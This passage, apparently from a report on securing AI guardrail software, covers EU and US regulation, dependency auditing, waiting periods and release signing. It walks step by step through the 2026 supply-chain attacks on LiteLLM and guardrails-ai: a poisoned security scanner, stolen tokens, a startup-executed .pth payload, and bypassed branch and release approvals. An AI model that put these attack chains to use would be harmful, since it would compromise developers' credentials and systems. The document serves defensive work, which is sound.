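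The Act is less clear about whether a manufacturer must report an attack that only gets past a guardrail. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A technique that reliably hides prompt injections from a detector could fit this definition if attackers are using it. A guard model that occasionally lets an insult through probably doesn't have a vulnerability in this sense, even if its recall is poor.

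There is still little evidence on how reporting works in practice, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the platform was live by mid-September. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026), the form for exploited vulnerabilities opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware, although the reporting deadline runs from that moment. Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. Manufacturers therefore need their own record of who knew what and when.

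### The bank

The Act places no duties on the bank, which only uses the software. The bank's supplier must fix vulnerabilities and warn it of attacks, and the bank can ask for more in the contract, such as a full SBOM. If the bank had installed the volunteer's library directly from PyPI, nobody would have owed it security updates. Either way, the EU's separate rules on digital resilience in finance require the bank to manage the risks of the technology it uses.

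The bank could itself become a manufacturer if it offers customers a mobile app. The app is a product, and any remote processing that the bank designed and the app needs to work counts as part of it. A guardrail behind the app's chat function would then probably fall within the Act, and the bank would have to check the guardrail's open-source components.

It is less clear whether the Act covers hosted guardrails. Software that customers only access remotely is not a product under the Act, according to the account of the final guidance in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act may therefore not cover a detector that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, although other EU security law covers larger cloud providers. Guardrails AI, however, used to run its validators' models on servers that its own downloadable software depended on. If those servers had stayed open, the Act would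 probably have treated them as part of the product.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, serve a prohibited purpose, or have to meet the Act's transparency rules. The open-source exceptions also don't cover components that someone sells or otherwise monetises.

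In the example, the legal duties depend on how the bank uses the assistant. Answering questions about opening hours is not high-risk, although the company must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is high-risk. If the company sold the assistant for that purpose, it is the provider and has most of the duties. If the company sold a general assistant and the bank decided to use it for credit decisions, the bank becomes the provider.

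Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The provider has to state the accuracy metrics in the instructions, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and take steps against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. The Act sets no minimum recall, but a provider that relies on a guardrail to meet these duties needs evidence that the guardrail works in that system. NeMo Guardrails, for example, used to pass text when it couldn't parse the guard model's answer. Providers are expected to deal with faults of this kind under Article 15, even if they didn't write the code.

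The volunteer doesn't have to help the provider produce that evidence. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The AI Act exempts those who publish tools and components under an open-source licence from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A guard model that can only label text is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose, though the larger model it is based on may qualify.

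A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. This does not extend to accuracy and robustness, so a provider has to prove separately that the guardrail catches what it should. If the bank is only the deployer, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Switching off a guardrail that the instructions require would breach those duties.

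None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards before they had to comply. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI was not delayed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

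### The United States

The US federal government sets software security requirements mainly through its purchasing. Memorandum M-26-05 of 23 January 2026 ended the common attestation requirement. It withdrew two earlier memoranda and criticised their "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the old attestation form and may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request, but no government-wide rule obliges them to do either.

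The administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestation into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Some suppliers disagreed with the administration about the burden. Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his members had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Their main concern was that it covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. He argued that any company with a mature security programme would produce the necessary records anyway.

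The end of the common form may make little practical difference to a guardrail supplier at first, since the supplier probably has to keep the same records for its European customers. But each agency could ask it different questions instead of using one form. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach.

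### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles covering an AI system from its design to the end of its life. Several of them suit guardrails well. Under the code, an organisation that uses a poorly documented model or component should assess the risk, add other safeguards and be able to justify its choice in writing. It should also re-run evaluations on models released by others before using them. In the example, these expectations would apply to both the bank and the company, because the code addresses those who operate AI systems as well as those who develop them.

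ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code and then turned it into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, subtitled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard also builds on security guidelines from British and American government agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It has a stronger status than the specification because national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved it, as the digital policy project CADE notes.

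A buyer can write the standard into a contract, and this is currently its main legal use for a deployer. Following the standard doesn't give a manufacturer the legal presumption that its product meets the Cyber Resilience Act. Only standards that the EU has cited for that purpose in its Official Journal give that presumption, and it had cited none by mid-September 2026.

### Who carries the burden

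Open-source developers began objecting to the Cyber Resilience Act as soon as the European Commission proposed it in 2022. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* recounts critics' warnings that the original draft could deter people from releasing their work. They feared that volunteers would have to do a manufacturer's paperwork for no pay. According to the Commission, the full duties fall on whoever places a product on the market, while those who only support its development have the lighter duties of a steward.

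The final text largely supports the Commission's position on volunteers. It excludes software that its maker doesn't monetise, protects stewards from fines, and makes manufacturers responsible for the free components they use. Even Fermigier (2026), a free-software advocate, accepts much of this, writing in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the adopted text and the July guidance spare individual contributors and projects that earn nothing.

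Maintainers still have reason to complain about unpaid work. Manufacturers must check components and report vulnerabilities, which will send more questions and patches to volunteer maintainers, but the Act does not require manufacturers to pay for the answers. Volunteers are free to ignore these requests, though conscientious ones will find that difficult. Foundations have duties under the Act but no new income, and they also have to help write the standards. StandICT.eu (2026), an EU-funded project on standardisation, reports that participants in this work have identified a need for financial support.

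Manufacturers also take on extra work if they keep their fixes in a private copy of the volunteer's library (a private fork), because they have to merge their changes into each new release. OpenSSF's *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026), a podcast episode with Dave Russo, discusses this burden. The duty to share patches gives companies a reason to work with the original project instead, but it doesn't require the maintainer to accept the patches.

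The Act is probably hardest on small companies that publish their guardrail code and sell something alongside it. They have nearly all the duties of a large manufacturer, and their main relief is simplified documentation and an exemption from fines for sending an early warning late. Many people in open source may not know which group they belong to. In June 2026, OpenSSF warned that 66% of practitioners were unaware of the Act's compliance deadline and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).

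The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. Companies could then fund some of this work by paying for assessments of the components they use, and one assessment of the volunteer's library could serve every company that builds on it. As Fermigier noted, the Commission had not yet created such a programme in September 2026.

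## Checking dependencies before and after installation

EU law will oblige manufacturers to check the components in their products, and much of that work is comparing a list of packages with a list of known flaws. A deployer can do the same with free tools. The check has four steps: resolve the full dependency tree, record it, match every version against published advisories, and work out which matches an attacker could exploit. The check is good at finding known vulnerabilities, but it can't find a malicious release until somebody has reported it.

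### A check of guardrails-ai

Every Python package declares which other packages it needs and which versions of them it accepts. An installer such as pip resolves the dependency tree by searching for a set of versions that satisfies all these declarations at once. Guardrails AI released version 0.10.0 of its framework, guardrails-ai, on 3 April 2026. depscope's copy of the metadata for that version contains 55 declarations, 27 of them required. The other 28 apply only to people who ask for an optional extra, such as support for Hugging Face models, or who work on the framework itself.

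LiteLLM is among the 27. The framework accepts versions from 1.37.14 to below 1.82.6, so a new installation would normally get 1.82.5. The guardrails-ai metadata lists only direct dependencies, so it omits packages such as httpx, a web library that LiteLLM uses. The number of transitive dependencies varies with the Python version, the operating system, the chosen extras and the date, so a deployer has to install the package in an empty environment and count the installed packages.

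The deployer then records the result in an SBOM. The deployer should download the validators first, because an SBOM made earlier would omit them and any packages installed with them.

In the matching step, a scanner looks up each name and version in the advisories. For instance, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* describes a flaw that let users run code in LiteLLM's gateway through a custom guardrail, and lists 1.82.0-stable as the fixed version. The scanner compares version numbers part by part, so 1.9.0 counts as older than 1.82.0. Because guardrails-ai 0.10.0 accepts both LiteLLM 1.81.0, which matches this advisory, and 1.82.5, which doesn't, an old installation could have the flaw while a new one does not. The scanner therefore needs the installed versions as well as the declared range.

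AI PatchLab found the seven LiteLLM advisories on 19 May using the free tool pip-audit. Earlier that month, depscope had listed no vulnerabilities for guardrails-ai 0.10.0 itself and rated it safe to use, although at least one of the seven, CVE-2026-42208, had been public since April.

The scan did not establish why Guardrails AI had set the limit at 1.82.6. The limit also excludes 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, the malicious LiteLLM versions of 24 March, and Guardrails AI 0.10.0 came out ten days after that attack. The limit may well have been a sensible precaution against malware, but within two months it was blocking security fixes. *guardrails-ai/guardrails* recommended raising or removing it. Deployers on the newer version 0.11.0 should also check which LiteLLM versions it allows.

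### Which matches matter

CVE-2026-42208 is the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's API key check. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker without an account could exploit it by sending the gateway a specially written `Authorization` header. An attacker probably can't reach the flaw in an application that uses guardrails-ai as a library and never starts LiteLLM's gateway. A team that runs the gateway should treat a match for this CVE as an emergency.

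Reachability tools automate this judgement by tracing which functions an application can call from its entry points. They work less well on Python programs that determine what to import at run time, such as guardrails-ai. AI PatchLab's scan found four places where the framework imports code by a name that isn't fixed in the source, which is how it discovers validators. A tool that can't follow those imports might report a flaw as unreachable even though a validator uses the vulnerable code.

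A supplier that has analysed a vulnerability can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. This is a machine-readable notice that a product is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement should include a reason, for example that the product doesn't contain the component, or never runs the vulnerable part of it. A scanner that supports VEX can then hide the match.

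In May 2026, after an attacker published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, LiteLLM gave its users the same kind of information in ordinary prose. Its *Security Update* (2026) explained that LiteLLM neither installs nor imports the package, because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web. A VEX statement would have let scanners use that explanation automatically, but it would have covered only LiteLLM. As LiteLLM pointed out, deployers were still at risk if their own application had installed the malicious package in the same environment. Deployers also have to take suppliers' VEX statements on trust, and suppliers have an obvious interest in fewer alerts.

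### Weights and datasets

An SBOM that lists only packages leaves out the guard model, which may make most of a guardrail's decisions. The deployer should add the exact revision of the weights, a hash of each weight file, the base model, any training datasets the maintainer has disclosed, and the licences for all of these. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, have fields for models and datasets.

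The file format is also worth recording, because a Python pickle file can run code when a program loads it. NeMo Guardrails switched its jailbreak detection model from pickle to ONNX in version 0.22.0, according to the release notes in *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.22.0*.

A deployer can record little more than a hosted detector's name and whatever version number the vendor provides. Advisory databases are also organised around packages, so a scanner will seldom find a warning about a particular set of weights. The recorded entries mainly help the deployer notice changes. If a weight file's hash differs from last month's, the deployer knows to test detection quality again.

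### Lockfiles and hashes

Once a set of packages has passed the check, the deployer needs to install exactly that set. A lockfile records the version of every package in the tree and a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. For example, PyPI lists a SHA-256 hash beginning `e353092d` for the installable file of guardrails-ai 0.9.1, and an installer that enforces hashes will reject a file with any other hash. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of the common command `pip freeze` is not a lockfile, because it records only names and versions.

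A version number alone doesn't guarantee a particular file. Until July 2026, an attacker with stolen publishing credentials could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, and anyone who had pinned the version but not the hash might have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement, in which Seth Larson said PyPI knew of no attacker who had tried this attack.

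Lockfiles keep dependencies at fixed versions, including any that are vulnerable. An unchanged lockfile that matched no advisories in March may match several by May. The deployer therefore has to repeat the matching step on a schedule, even if it installs nothing new.

### How common the problem is

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the dependencies of 52 open-source language model projects on GitHub. The projects' code imported 482 different packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library, and the researchers collected 890 vulnerabilities in these packages from Snyk's database. Of the 33 projects with a configuration file specifying dependency versions (the paper gives 30 elsewhere), 25 (75.8%) had a file that allowed at least one vulnerable version.

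Pinning gave only limited protection against known vulnerabilities, which affected 19.8% of the exact versions that projects specified and 28.5% of the looser ranges. The real gap may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it was, and a new installation usually takes the newest version in the range.

Only nine of the 52 projects had merged a change that dealt with a vulnerability. When projects did update a vulnerable package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release.

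The repositories hold the code of language models, not guardrails. The 75.8% is the share of projects with something to investigate, and it does not show whether an attacker could reach the flaws. The delay before disclosure is probably the most relevant finding for a guardrail deployer. Half of the vulnerabilities had existed for more than 56.2 months before anyone published them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Software can therefore have many undisclosed flaws even when a scan finds no matches.

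### A smaller tree

Choosing software with fewer dependencies is one way to reduce this work. Depscope listed 42 dependency entries for NeMo Guardrails 0.21.0, released in March 2026. These covered 38 different packages, because numpy appeared four times and onnxruntime twice. LiteLLM was not among them, but five belonged to LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. Anyone who installed the guardrail had to track advisories for those five packages and all their dependencies.

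NVIDIA made LangChain optional in version 0.22.0, released on 22 May. According to the release notes, reproduced in GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), many customers had asked for this. The framework now has its own small client, built on httpx, for any model service compatible with OpenAI's interface. The release also made server-only packages optional.

The benefit depends on the deployer's setup. According to NVIDIA, a team that uses Anthropic's or Cohere's models through the framework still has to install LangChain, which brings back the old dependency tree. A team on an OpenAI-compatible service no longer has to investigate LangChain flaws that it could never have triggered, but it now relies on NVIDIA to find and fix flaws in the new client. The change does not help deployers who still install version 0.21.0 or earlier.

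### How a security scanner let attackers into LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that does the kind of check described above and that LiteLLM ran automatically in its release pipeline.

On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP took over part of Trivy's distribution. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the attackers rewrote the version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to point to malicious code. A project that had pinned the component to a tag would have received that code without changing anything. For this reason, PyPI recommends pinning such components to a commit hash. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through JavaScript packages and another security scanner, Checkmarx KICS, to LiteLLM.

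LiteLLM's pipeline installed whatever version of Trivy was current. As Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explained, all its steps shared one environment on the build service CircleCI, so the malicious scanner could copy the credentials for publishing to PyPI and send them to the attackers. (Snyk's account has GitHub Actions instead, but LiteLLM's executives should know their own pipeline.)

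The attackers then uploaded their own packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file named `litellm_init.pth`, which Python executes whenever it starts. The second version could therefore steal an application's keys even if the application never imported LiteLLM, so reachability analysis doesn't help against malicious packages of this sort.

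The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys and API keys, and sent them to a domain that the attackers had registered the day before to resemble LiteLLM's. On servers managed with Kubernetes, it also tried to install a back door on every machine in the cluster.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery: whenever Python started, it launched another copy of Python, which launched another, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who had received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency of a plugin, traced the crash to the package and reported it publicly at 11:48. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the report with 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds, and closed it using a LiteLLM maintainer's account.

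Ordinary dependency checks would not have protected the first victims, because no advisory existed yet. Checking hashes against PyPI would not have helped either, because the attackers had valid credentials and PyPI listed the correct hashes for the malicious files. A lockfile made before 24 March did protect users by keeping the installer on an older version. LangWatch, whose products depend on LiteLLM, credits its lockfiles with keeping the malware out (*A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability*, 2026). LiteLLM's own Docker image was unaffected for a similar reason.

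LiteLLM's SBOM would not have revealed the danger from Trivy, because the scanner was a tool in the pipeline and not part of the published package. An organisation needs a second inventory for its build tools, with scanners given high priority because they often have wide access to the systems they inspect. A scanner does not need the credentials used to publish packages. Running it in a separate environment, as LiteLLM has since planned to do, limits the damage even if nobody notices that the scanner is malicious.

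On 23 March, a message on the public oss-security mailing list warned that the Trivy attack was still going on and seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026) quoted it the next day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, which reported the attack on LiteLLM. Giskard (2026), which makes AI testing software, counts LiteLLM's failure to replace its credentials after the Trivy compromise among its avoidable mistakes. That criticism assumes the credentials were stolen before 24 March, but Snyk dates the theft to that day.

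### Forty minutes or three hours

Accounts of the attack differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeated that figure. According to *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. Snyk estimated that the versions were available for about three hours.

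The two short figures can't cover the whole exposure. Forty minutes after the first upload was 11:19, and McMahon did not publish his report until 11:48. PyPI received its first malware report an hour and 19 minutes after the first upload and quarantined the project an hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI's figure is the best one because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine. By that figure, the quarantine began at about 13:11, reasonably close to Snyk's approximate time of 13:38.

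For anyone searching old build logs, LiteLLM itself recommended a wider window, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

PyPI concluded from download counts that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no effective version pin and were taking the newest release. The malicious releases were downloaded more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of around 1,700. Hnyk found that, of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% specified its version in a way that allowed the malicious releases.

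The number of victims is much less certain. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines, possibly including some at Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce. But SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caveat that the figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Both numbers could be right, because one download can serve many pipelines if a company keeps a local copy, but CloudSEK's figure can't be a count of confirmed thefts.

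### Waiting before installing

The most popular remedy after the attack was a waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown. The deployer sets its installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, and hopes that somebody will discover a malicious release in that time. PyPI recommends applying the setting to every project on a machine, which also covers transitive dependencies like the one that reached McMahon. The installer uv already supported it in March, and pip was due to add a similar option in April. GitHub's update tool Dependabot now waits three days by default, according to a GitHub notice that Willison quotes.

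The record of recent attacks favours the idea:

| Malicious release | Time after publication |
|---|---|
| litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | About 2 hours to discovery |
| Axios | About 3 hours to discovery |

The first two times come from PyPI. The guardrails-ai figure, for the May attack, comes from Lutra Security's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), and the figure for Axios, a JavaScript library, comes from Datadog Security Labs. A 12-hour wait would probably have been enough in all four cases. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks over a longer period. Eight had a window of less than a week, but a seven-day wait would not have been enough for the other two.

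Critics reply that attackers will adapt. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a package's age is a weak substitute for knowing whether it is safe, because malware can behave normally until the wait is over. Sonatype sells information about package safety, but Datadog, which recommends waiting periods, makes the same point about delayed malware. Semgrep, also a security vendor, defends a one-week wait in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), arguing that researchers catch most malicious versions within hours or days and that few developers need a release that new.

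Waiting periods also have a free-rider problem. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because he had installed it and his computer crashed. If everybody had waited three days, no crash would have exposed it that morning. Waiting still works as long as security researchers keep looking for malware. They regularly scan new uploads to PyPI, and in the telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine.

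A three-day wait might not have protected LiteLLM itself. Snyk says the scanner stole the credentials on 24 March, five days after the attackers compromised Trivy. If that is right, the wait would already have expired. Isolating the scanner would have worked regardless of the date.

Waiting to install ordinary updates does little harm. At the rate BerriAI released versions in November 2026, a LiteLLM deployer who waited three days before installing each release would usually have been about seven versions behind, counting pre-releases, and would hardly have noticed.

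Delaying an update is riskier when it contains a security fix. Attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-42208 within 36 hours of its disclosure. If a fix is released at the same time as its advisory and attacks begin that quickly, a deployer that waits three days to install it is exposed to them for at least a day and a half, and one that waits a week is exposed for at least five and a half days.

The delay is often shorter in practice because the waiting period starts with the release of the fixed version, not the advisory. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 68.9% of vulnerabilities before disclosure. If the fixed version has been on PyPI for a week when the advisory comes out, the waiting period is already over. Waiting is riskier for the 28% that maintainers fixed only after disclosure, because attackers may already know about the flaw when the fix arrives.

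Most organisations should therefore combine a waiting period with an exception for security updates. Dependabot and another update tool, Renovate, make this exception by default. It works only if the tool has an advisory for the fix, so a fix that a maintainer releases without one will wait like any other update. The exception also brings back a little of the risk that the waiting period was meant to avoid. A deployer that uses it should install the exact version named in the advisory, because the newest version may be one that nobody has examined yet.

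## Proving that a release is the one its maintainers meant to publish

A deployer who installs the version that an advisory recommends still has to know that the file came from the project's maintainers. In 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish malware as new versions of guardrail software, guardrails-ai 0.10.1 in May and LiteLLM 1.107.0 in October. A deployer can check a release's hash, signature and provenance record, and can sometimes rebuild the software to see whether the result is the same. These checks prove different things, and none proves that the code is harmless.

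### Hashes and signatures

If a downloaded file has the SHA-256 hash recorded in a lockfile, the file hasn't changed since the lockfile was created. The hash doesn't show who made the file, and in March PyPI listed correct hashes even for the malicious LiteLLM packages.

A digital signature links the file to a key. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, but not that the maintainers meant to publish it. A thief who has the key can make equally valid signatures, and an uncompromised pipeline will build and sign malicious code if someone submits it.

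LiteLLM began signing its Docker images just after the March attack, with version 1.83.0-nightly. It uses cosign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, and at first signed every release with one stored private key. Deployers could fetch the public key from LiteLLM's source repository by release tag or commit hash. LiteLLM recommended the commit hash, because an attacker who controlled the repository could point the tag at a different key.

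Stored keys are also awkward to replace. LiteLLM changed its key on 23 October, two days after the second attack. Any deployer who had pinned the old key then had to decide whether the new one was genuine, with little to distinguish a legitimate change from another attack. Waiting would have been reasonable until 30 October, when LiteLLM reported that the commit that changed the key "now shows as verified on GitHub" and that it had added the new key's fingerprint to its incident report.

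In November, LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This method still uses a key, but only briefly. The release workflow (an automated job on GitHub) requests a token from GitHub that identifies the repository and the workflow file. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new key to that identity. The workflow signs the image and discards the key. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, where maintainers can look for signatures they don't recognise.

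The deployer now checks the signer's identity instead of a key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the verification command for version 1.114.0-dev.1, which accepts only images signed by the file `release.yml` on the main branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`. There is no stored key to steal, but anyone who can change that file, or change what it builds, can obtain a genuine signature. The repository appears to be the one attackers altered in October.

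### Provenance and the SLSA levels

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a file. It lets a deployer find out, for example, that a package came from an unfamiliar repository or from a developer's laptop. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF specification, grades how much protection a project's process gives. It has one scale for builds and another for source code:

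| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | The code is in a version control system |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | The system preserves the history of protected branches and issues signed records about each revision |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The system continuously enforces the organisation's rules on protected branches |
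| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people review every change to a protected branch |

At build level 3, a malicious build step can't easily forge the provenance record. But the build levels don't cover whether the right people requested the build or the source was good. If somebody uses a level 3 service to build malicious code, the provenance record will still be accurate. The source levels, which OpenSSF added in version 1.2 of the specification in late 2025, partly fill this gap.

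Provenance may not identify a product's code if the project keeps its release workflow in a separate repository. GitHub's provenance names the repository and commit that ran the workflow. In LiteLLM's case, that would be the release repository, but the workflow may fetch the product's code from elsewhere. SLSA has a field for such inputs but doesn't require the list to be complete, so a deployer could confirm that the provenance names the expected release repository and still not know which code went into the package.

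### Trusted Publishing and attestations on PyPI

Maintainers used to upload packages to PyPI with a long-lived token, often stored among the secrets of their build service. Under Trusted Publishing, a maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the project. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, which PyPI exchanges for an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. An attacker who copies the build service's stored secrets therefore doesn't get a PyPI token. PyPI does not vouch for packages published this way.

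PyPI also accepts attestations, signed statements that tie a file's hash to the workflow that published it. GitHub workflows that use PyPI's official publishing action with Trusted Publishing create them by default, using Sigstore's temporary keys. A deployer can see them on the project's PyPI page or check them with `pypi-attestations`. A missing attestation is a warning sign only if the project's releases normally have them, in which case somebody may have uploaded the new release from outside the pipeline.

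### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. A deployer who rebuilds a release and gets a file with the published hash knows that the release came from that source, without having to trust the maintainer's build service or signing key. The match doesn't show that the source is safe or that the maintainers meant to use it.

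Few projects make it easy to check a release by rebuilding it, because timestamps, file order and small differences between compiler versions can all change the result. Plain Python packages are the easiest to check, since a deployer can compare most of their files directly with the source. LiteLLM's package is becoming harder to check. Releasebot's notes for version 1.114.0-dev.1 mention a compiled Rust module and a change that stops developers from committing the built administration dashboard to the repository. A deployer can check both parts against the source only by rebuilding them.

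Guard models are even harder to reproduce, because training is expensive and seldom produces the same weights twice. A deployer can verify that a weight file is the one the maintainer published, but can't recreate it from the training data.

### The guardrails-ai compromise of May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published guardrails-ai 0.10.1 on PyPI. The project's advisory, as OSV reproduces it, lists anyone who installed that version on 11 May as affected. In UTC, which many servers use for their logs, the release came at about 1 a.m. on 12 May, so a deployer who searched those logs only for 11 May would have missed the whole attack.

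According to the security company Gurucul's summary of the project's longer advisory, the attacker stole an employee's GitHub personal access token and used it to trigger workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. Those workflows exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish 0.10.1. Safety, another security company, notes in its vulnerability database that the malicious code could run with the privileges of whatever process installed or imported the package.

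Guardrails AI reported that the malicious version had sent no requests to the company's servers, and that the company's logs contained no evidence of user data leaving through its systems. This is only slightly reassuring, because malware normally sends stolen data to the attacker.

Comparing the package with its source would have exposed the attack. A deployer could first have looked in the GitHub repository for a tag named `v0.10.1`. A missing tag alone would have been a good reason to stop. The deployer could then have unpacked the file without importing it and compared it with the `v0.10.0` tag, which the maintainers later confirmed was clean. A genuine 0.10.1 would also have differed from 0.10.0, so the deployer would have had to read the differences. But a release with that number should contain small fixes, so new code that runs on import and collects credentials would have stood out.

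The stolen token might also have let the attacker create a matching tag containing the malicious code. Comparing the release with that tag would have found nothing wrong, but comparing it with the previous release would still have shown the new code, so both checks are worth doing.

Trusted Publishing would have made this attack harder because there would have been no stored PyPI token for the workflows to expose. It might not have prevented the attack, since the attacker could already trigger workflows and might have run the one that publishes releases. To block that route, maintainers can require a second person to approve every publication. The attacker would then have needed a second identity, which the attackers of LiteLLM did have five months later.

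### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM published several explanations of the October attack while still investigating it, and some were wrong. A Korean summary from 23 October, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), repeats the company's early belief that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment. Wang (2026) wrote the full account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, with LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen. It corrects the earlier updates.

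On 27 May, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit removes it from the branch's visible history, but anyone who has already copied the key can still use it.

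The key worked for another four and a half months. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. Proposing changes requires only narrow permissions, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker full control of every repository. Because the owner had passed two-factor authentication when creating the token, GitHub didn't require it again before sensitive actions.

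The attacker then added commits to branches of internal repositories to run workflows that copied out any secrets they could access. The stolen secrets included the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges. With several identities, the attacker could propose a change as one person and approve it as another, which looks normal in an audit log.

LiteLLM publishes its releases from a separate repository with strict approval rules. An attacker proposed a change that would make that repository fetch the package from a malicious one, but couldn't get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change.

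Normally, an authorised engineer must start a release, and it must be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had temporarily relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start a release and another to approve it. The official pipeline then built, signed and published the malware as version 1.107.0.

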